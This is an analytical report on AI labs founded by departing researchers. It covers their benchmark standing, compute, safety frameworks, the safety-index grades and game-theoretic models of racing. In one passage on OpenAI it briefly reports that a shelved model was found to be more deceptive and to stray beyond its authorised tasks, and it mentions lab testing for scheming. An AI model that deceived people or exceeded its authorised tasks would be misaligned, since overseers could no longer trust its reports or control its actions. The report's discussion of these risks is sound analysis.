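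Fewer of the older labs have stayed independent. Of the five founded in 2021 and 2022, only Anthropic is still independent, compared with two of the three founded in 2023 and both founded in 2024. The newer labs may just have had less time to run into trouble. SSI and Reflection have raised billions of dollars and do not yet need to support themselves from sales. All ten labs were prominent enough to attract press coverage, so a complete list would probably contain more failures.

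## How many frontier competitors exist because of these departures?

People who left AI labs have founded dozens of companies, but only Anthropic was among the three leading model developers in November 2026. A looser definition of "frontier" would include xAI, and a still looser one would include Mistral. If nobody had left, someone else might have built an equivalent of some of these labs. The departures probably account for one extra competitor at the top and one or two further down.

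### Counting by test scores

The count below uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the combined test score on which Mistral Large 4 got 26. A developer counts as a frontier competitor if its best model scores within a chosen distance of the leader's, and as a spinout if most of its founders had left existing AI labs. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October and based 60% of the score on tests with private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train a model for the tests.

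These are the developers' best scores on that version between late October and mid-November:

| Developer | Score | Who started it | Spinout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | Seven people from OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI | about 62 | Entrepreneurs and researchers, including Ilya Sutskever from Google | No |
| Google | about 60 | Division of an older company | No |
| Moonshot AI | 46 | Chinese researchers and engineers | No |
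| Meta | 44 | Division of an older company | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 50 at most | Elon Musk and eleven others, mostly from AI labs | Yes, loosely |
| DeepSeek | 32 | The head of a Chinese hedge fund | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 32 | Researchers at Tsinghua University | No |
| Mistral | 26 | Three people from DeepMind and Meta | Yes |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above a model that had scored 57, which gives OpenAI's score of 62. xAI's score is an upper limit, because in late October the five best models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the next, from Google, scored 50.

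| Bar | Developers above it | Spinouts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 55 (within 10 points of the leader) | 3 | Anthropic |
| 40 (within 25 points) | 5, or 6 with xAI | Anthropic, perhaps xAI |
| 25 (within 40 points) | at least 9 | Anthropic, xAI, Mistral |

Lowering the bar triples the number of developers, but spinouts never make up much more than a third of them. The count at the lowest bar is a minimum, because MiniMax, Xiaomi and Alibaba would probably clear 25 today. In June, on an older version of the index, the Chinese company MiniMax scored the same as DeepSeek, and the phone maker Xiaomi was two points behind (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, Alibaba's model beat DeepSeek's by four points, according to Artificial Analysis. Thinking Machines might also clear 25. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists a score of 20 for Inkling 2 Mini, but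 that is the company's smallest model.

OpenAI is the most important borderline case. Sutskever left Google to help start it, but Sam Altman, Musk and Greg Brockman did not come from AI labs, so it does not count as a spinout under the rule. If one prominent founder from another lab were enough, two of the top three developers would count as spinouts instead of one.

### Other dates and other tests

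Rankings can change within months. In January 2026 three developers were nearly tied on the index, with OpenAI at 50, Anthropic at 49 and Google at 48, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported. In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50. By mid-July Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai and Meta did too, bringing the total to six. Google was not among the six, and Artificial Analysis (2026) still ranked it seventh in early September, but two months later it was third.

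These scores come from several versions of the index, so a developer's score in January can't be compared with its score in November. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who catalogues model designs, warns that a new version can change a model's score even when the model is the same. The October update moved Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model from an open-weight developer, from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. The number of spinouts near the top changes much less than the ranking, because Anthropic was in the leading group each time and xAI was in it only in the summer.

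Other tests would produce a different list. On GDPval-AA, which has models do office tasks from 44 occupations, the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot scored 1866, 1857 and 1856, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The margin of error is about ±25 points, so the three are tied. No OpenAI model is in the top fifteen, although OpenAI created the underlying tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on an index combining many tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

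A model's score also depends on how long it works on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, a slightly larger gap than the one between Anthropic's best model and Meta's. A customer who won't pay for maximum effort may therefore have more competing suppliers than the top bar suggests.

### Counting by computing power

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use, and began with the five biggest American ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Two of the five are spinouts. The estimates include both rented and owned chips (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), so they don't undercount Anthropic, which rents most of its capacity.

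xAI does better on this measure than on test scores. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4, with about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Other labs may have done larger runs without disclosing enough for an estimate. Still, xAI's test scores have not matched its computing power.

Most other spinouts use far less compute. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter per token, so Inkling required about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, about a forty-fifth of Grok 4's total. Inkling came out a year after Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so the gap between Inkling and the largest models of its own time was probably wider.

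### Where the Chinese labs came from

None of the Chinese developers in the table is a spinout of an American lab. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, had made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded with machine learning and already owned thousands of Nvidia chips. He hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities. Tang Jie and other researchers at Tsinghua University started Zhipu in 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

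Moonshot has the closest American ties. Its main founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked with Google researchers on two well-known language-model papers. A co-founder, Wu Yuxin, was a research engineer at Meta's AI lab. But Yang had returned to China and started another company years before Moonshot, so Moonshot is a spinout only in a loose sense.

MiniMax is a spinout of SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company where its founder, Yan Junjie, had been a vice president.

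A Chinese lab might still depend on an American spinout if it trains its model on the answers of the spinout's model. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 this way, by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that experts raised doubts about this. If Kratsios was right, Anthropic's founding helped create a second competitor, Moonshot.

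### Who gets the money

Business customers concentrate their spending on the same three developers that lead the index. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. That left 12% for everyone else, including Meta, Mistral and Cohere. Menlo led one of Anthropic's funding rounds, so it profits if other investors believe Anthropic is winning.

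Another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs at large companies and reported in early 2026 that 78% used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. Each investor published the measure on which the company it had invested in came first. The two results can both be true, because a company can use several models and spend most of its money on one.

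Companies' own revenue figures also show that Anthropic is far ahead of other spinouts. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. Mistral hoped to reach $1 billion a year by December.

### Many founded, few at the frontier

Eleven of the fourteen well-known spinouts in the family tree at the start are missing from the ranking above. Six of those eleven started in 2025 or 2026, so it is too early to judge them. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public more than two years after its founding, and took about another year to rival OpenAI's best. Some of the new companies, such as AMI Labs, aren't building the kind of model that the index measures.

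A company below the frontier can still add competition. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, suggests that Thinking Machines could fill a gap in the US market, where Meta has moved towards closed models and businesses that want open models often choose Chinese ones. Thinking Machines therefore competes with the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai for some customers, but not yet with OpenAI for the most difficult work.

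### If the founders had stayed

Counting spinouts overstates the effect of the departures if other people would have built similar labs anyway. There are three main alternatives to consider.

The founders could have stayed and strengthened the parent lab. OpenAI lost about a dozen people to Anthropic, including those who had led GPT-3, yet it released ChatGPT within two years and GPT-4 a few months later. No competitor clearly matched GPT-4 for about a year. OpenAI therefore had enough other talent to keep its lead for some time, and it might have kept it longer with Anthropic's founders. Gemini improved after Noam Shazeer returned to Google, which also suggests that individuals can matter. If Anthropic's founders had stayed, there would be one fewer leading company and OpenAI would probably be stronger, but it is hard to see how they could have, given how badly the executives were getting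 on by 2020.

Anthropic's seven founders could also have joined another lab. Dario Amodei considered DeepMind in 2019, and most researchers who leave a lab take a job at an existing one. If all seven had gone to DeepMind, Google might have released a strong chatbot sooner, though Shazeer's failure to persuade it to release one suggests that a shortage of skilled staff wasn't the obstacle. In this case too, there would be one fewer frontier competitor.

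Finally, other people might have founded the missing company. The case for this is good at the lower bars. Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had published most of the necessary methods by early 2023. By the end of 2024, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba had models that roughly matched or beat the original GPT-4, and four of those six companies were not spinouts. DeepSeek showed that a team with almost no experience at American labs could catch up by combining published methods with its own.

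Amazon also wanted a partner to compete with Microsoft and OpenAI, and if Anthropic had not existed, it could have offered its $8 billion to another lab. A shortage of chips need not have stopped a lab with that much money, because frontier labs were using less than half of the world's AI compute even in May 2026 (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

But money and published methods have rarely been enough to reach the top. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are far richer than Anthropic was, and none of them has a model within 10 points of the leader. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company started by a Stanford professor and two entrepreneurs, released a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in August 2021 but later fell behind. Cohere, Inflection and Adept were looking for money at about the same time as Anthropic, and none became a frontier lab. They were spinouts too, so they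 could not have replaced Anthropic if nobody had left. Few other teams had both the unusual experience of Anthropic's founders and their early start.

Research on how followers catch up is inconclusive. A lab that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, leaving more of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI tested this with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before going public, and only MiniMax's fit the prediction.

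Without Anthropic, there would most likely be two developers above the highest bar instead of three. Musk would probably have started a lab even without the departures, because he had the money and a strong wish to compete with OpenAI. He would have hired whomever he could, perhaps from universities. Mistral is harder to replace. Aleph Alpha, a German company that started four years earlier, could have filled the same role, but it had largely given up competing on general models by 2024.

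Departures may matter more for the labs being founded now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that frontier labs are disclosing less about their work. In 2023, an outsider could learn much of what was needed from papers. When labs keep their methods secret, hiring someone who has used them is one of the few ways to learn them.

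## Have labs founded over safety behaved more safely?

Anthropic has a somewhat better safety record than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mainly because it discloses more and has stronger governance. It has no clear lead on controlling AI more capable than people, the problem that worried its founders most, since outside reviewers think no company has an adequate plan for it. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the other lab whose founders put safety first, has published too little to judge.

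### What each lab has published

Outsiders judge a lab's safety mostly by the documents it publishes. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what safeguards each one requires. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its risks and the lab's tests. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with safety frameworks by early 2026. SSI and Thinking Machines were not among them.

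| Lab | First safety framework | Testing and outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Strong tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research; few outside testers |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Broadest range of tests and outside testers, but some outside testing came after wide internal use |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Similar tests, reported in less detail; no formal audit |
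| Thinking Machines | None by early 2026 | Arranged outside testing of Inkling 2 Small before the planned release of its weights |
| SSI | None by early 2026 | No model released |

Safety frameworks are only promises, and the lab with the strongest framework may not do the most in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 49% and OpenAI 35% for the governance rules in their frameworks, but warned that a company's internal practice could be better or worse than its documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

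### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0), and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades. These are the results for the three leaders and the two other spinouts:

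| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

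The three spinouts came first, seventh and last, so leaving an older lab does not in itself make a company more careful. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is largest in governance. The two tie on risk assessment and on existential safety, which covers plans to keep very powerful AI under control. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

The index also rewards disclosure, because reviewers can credit only what they can see. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and xAI and Mistral did not answer its survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users add their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may explain part of Mistral's score, but Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models, and each scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Companies that release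 open-weight models can also still publish a safety framework.

The institute has ties to both sides of the argument about Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute. The institute's chair, its president and one of the seven reviewers later signed a public statement against Anthropic.

Military work is the best test of conduct in the index, because it put principle and revenue in conflict. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But reviewers also criticised it over a reported link between its technology and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a person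 had made the final decision. Anthropic gave up money to keep its limits, but those limits allow more than many people would expect.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, which it called its Responsible Scaling Policy. It took the idea from the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy concerned catastrophes that would kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

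Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. Such a model might give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A level-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show an early ability to act on its own. Before training one, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic released it, expert testers had to try to misuse it and find no catastrophic risk. If Anthropic became able to build models before it had the safeguards they required, it would pause.

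Anthropic (2023) also stated as policy that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global disaster.

Anthropic kept many of its safety commitments. In May 2025 it switched on its level-3 safeguards, including programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also checked its own compliance, and reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. These were minor lapses, and few companies would have published them.

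Anthropic missed or weakened other commitments. It had promised to write the level-4 rules before it reached level 3, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined them. The same month it activated level 3, it also narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders.

### What changed in February 2026

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language. The change was the last of several steps that made Anthropic's promises depend more on its competitors:

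| Version | What Anthropic would do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Possibly lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Keep its existing safeguards, but add the most demanding ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

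Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to show that the models are safe. Passing them doesn't prove that the models are dangerous, though. Second, governments have done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, a company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

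Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with disclosure. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports. It also clarified that it can still choose to pause.

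Williams and Freund disliked the new, openly weaker policy at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception, which would have rewarded the company for playing down the danger of its own models. But under the new policy, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it does not excuse the way Anthropic presented the old one. Anthropic had anticipated competition in its 2023 policy and rejected it as a justification, and many people trusted the company partly for that reason. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the lab, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause. Nobody could hold it to the promise, either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI labs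 write and revise these commitments themselves and have no forum where they must justify their safety decisions.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for rules that suit it.

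*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that signatories seldom agree about AI. Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Some have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI.

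The first charge is largely accurate, though it applies to OpenAI too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI. Anthropic usually answers that careful developers should be at the frontier if others will build the technology anyway.

Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges, as charged, but mostly in the open. It announced the February change and explained it at length, though it narrowed a security requirement quietly in May 2025. Its record on lobbying is mixed. In 2024 it pressed California to soften a proposed AI safety law, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder one that passed.

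Some of Anthropic's own staff have raised concerns about its approach to safety. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with some of what Coxon said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Fortune, 2026).

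A company with no such plan is hard to call safe in any ordinary sense. But the statement does not mean that OpenAI or Google is safer, so people can accept it and still think Anthropic is the most careful of the leading labs.

### Does a careful lab raise its rivals' standards?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Anthropic says this partly worked, because OpenAI and DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The dates are consistent with that claim. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and link them to safeguards.

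However, when Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, with developing this kind of policy. In May 2023, four months before the announcement, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had jointly proposed testing models for dangerous abilities.

Governments were also asking for such policies. Britain requested them from the leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea. OpenAI announced a week before that summit that it was writing a policy. DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce frameworks by February 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the frameworks then in existence had appeared in 2025.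 The government deadline therefore explains most companies' frameworks better than Anthropic's example does.

Anthropic probably influenced the form of OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety frameworks and may have hastened them. Its example also helped lawmakers, because they could require something a successful company already did. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks.

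There is also some evidence of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes as a weakness that both companies had already released the models.

Rivals that copy a careful lab's improvements may also copy its retreats. OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their commitments, and one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute blamed Anthropic for undermining frameworks "across the board". But OpenAI gave itself room to relax its requirements in response to competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so it is doubtful that OpenAI was following Anthropic. Anthropic had, however, widened its own exception six months before OpenAI's change, so influence could have run in either direction. Both may instead have been responding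 to the same competition.

Mistral had not published a framework by the summer of 2026, nearly three years after Anthropic did. Anthropic's example seems to have had little effect on Mistral, whose leaders play down catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI after its safety researchers left

A careful lab can also make its founders' former lab less careful by hiring away the people who argued for caution there. The clearest case is Superalignment, an OpenAI team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that worked on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Within days of the two leaders' resignations in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

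Leike complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had never given the team the promised fifth of its computing power. Leike joined Anthropic that month to do similar work. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), followed him in August and later joined Thinking Machines.

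OpenAI lost two successive leaders of this research to Anthropic within three months. But if Leike and Fortune are right, OpenAI had neglected the team before anyone left, so weak support for safety led to the departures, which may then have weakened that support further. Anthropic gave these researchers a place to continue their work, and may also have made it easier for them to stop arguing with OpenAI.

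OpenAI has still exercised some caution since then. In September 2024 it gave a board committee the power to delay releases over safety. Two years later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

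OpenAI's decision to hold back a flagship model during intense competition is better evidence of caution than any framework. The decision was also partly in its commercial interest, because customers don't want a deceptive model that goes beyond its instructions. It shows that OpenAI could still stop a release after Sutskever, Leike and Anthropic's founders had left. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have stopped other releases if they had stayed.

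### Labs that outsiders cannot check

SSI has not released a chatbot, so the absence of harm to users is little evidence of its safety. A powerful model can be dangerous before release if someone steals it or if it acts against its developers' wishes inside the company. SSI has published no tests, safety research or rules for when it would stop development.

Thinking Machines did not start as a safety project, but outsiders can at least examine its open-weight models. Neither it nor SSI is under much formal pressure to disclose more. California's law reserves its main requirements for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. SSI has no product to sell, and Thinking Machines used only about a tenth of that much computation to train Inkling. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and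 SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord does not include SSI, Thinking Machines or any other neolab. Most neolabs are well behind the frontier, so the omission may matter little for now, but SSI could reach the frontier without ever having released a weaker model for outsiders to test.

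## Have the departures made AI companies race harder?

The departures have probably made AI companies race somewhat harder, meaning that they spend less time or care on safety than they otherwise would, for fear that a rival will beat them. Even a careful lab can make AI more dangerous if its existence makes rivals hurry. The best evidence is ChatGPT, which OpenAI reportedly rushed out in 2022 partly because it had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. But Google and Chinese labs have put similar pressure on OpenAI, and most of that pressure would have existed without any spinouts.

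### A model with two teams, then three

The best-known model of an AI race is older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a skill, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
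- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

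s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams, safety falls to 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

Armstrong and his colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

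| Setting | What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters little, high enmity (μ = 1, e = 1) | Nobody's skill | 50% | 67% |
| | Its own skill | 67% | 75% |
| | Everyone's skill | 67% | 75% |
| Skill matters a lot, moderate enmity (μ = 4, e = 0.5) | Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% |
| | Its own skill | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| | Everyone's skill | 12% | 17% |

Adding a third team usually increases the danger, but it reduces the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

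AI labs today are probably closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's skill, because they compare their released models on public tests. In that case, an extra lab adds danger. A departure after a quarrel may also increase enmity between companies. For example, once Dario Amodei ran a competitor, his distrust of Sam Altman gave him another reason not to let OpenAI win.

### What later models change

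In the 2013 model, each new team comes from outside with its own skills, whereas a spinout takes people from an existing lab. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to the spinout case by dividing a fixed pool of resources among firms, which each split their share between speed and safety. In its model, when there are more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

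Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets each new lab bring its own chips. Labs in this model hurry for two reasons. A catastrophe would harm all of them, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Arriving early also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize from the others. Gan applies the model to the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human scientists:

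| Labs | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used to set the model's other numbers. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, but even the direction depends on how the labs' dangers add up. In the table, total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth lab can make the others slow down, because each expects less from the prize and has relatively more to lose. Total danger still rises in every such case Gan calculated, up to five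 labs.

Two firms can also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, because a disaster would end its profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

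Secrecy has opposite effects in the two models. Armstrong's teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms find it harder to hold back if rivals can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a large lead before anyone responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. Since real labs can react, Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is probably the better guide.

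Researchers disagree on whether greater danger produces restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that rivals will race however large the catastrophe would be. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early to gain an advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. These models explain how an extra lab could cause harm, but determining whether one did requires evidence about particular decisions.

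### OpenAI began as an answer to DeepMind

The race started before the first spinouts. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI launched that December. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

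These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In another, from September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected to Musk's wish to control OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create.

These private emails show that fear of a dominant lab led people to found a second one. Anthropic's founders later reasoned similarly about OpenAI. There is much less evidence that OpenAI's founding made DeepMind less careful. Altman warned Musk in 2015 that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, but that was competition for staff and did not involve safety testing.

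### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it first used the model for safety research, and began offering it to customers only when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. Meanwhile, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, although nobody can know whether Claude would have become one.

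Anthropic's restraint did not prevent a race. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks. The New York Times had reported earlier that OpenAI had planned to wait for GPT-4 but changed its plans in mid-November 2022, partly because some executives feared a rival would upstage them. OpenAI adapted an older model and released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

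Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. According to The Times, OpenAI also wanted to collect feedback to help improve GPT-4. But in both accounts, OpenAI feared a competitor, which The Atlantic identifies as Anthropic. If OpenAI knew about the chatbot but not about the decision to hold it back, this is an example of the secrecy problem that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

ChatGPT then made Google hurry. In January 2023 the Times reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products and to reconsider how much risk it would accept. This is racing in the strict sense, and Anthropic may have contributed to it indirectly. If so, it probably made Google react only months sooner, since OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, which would have alarmed Google too.

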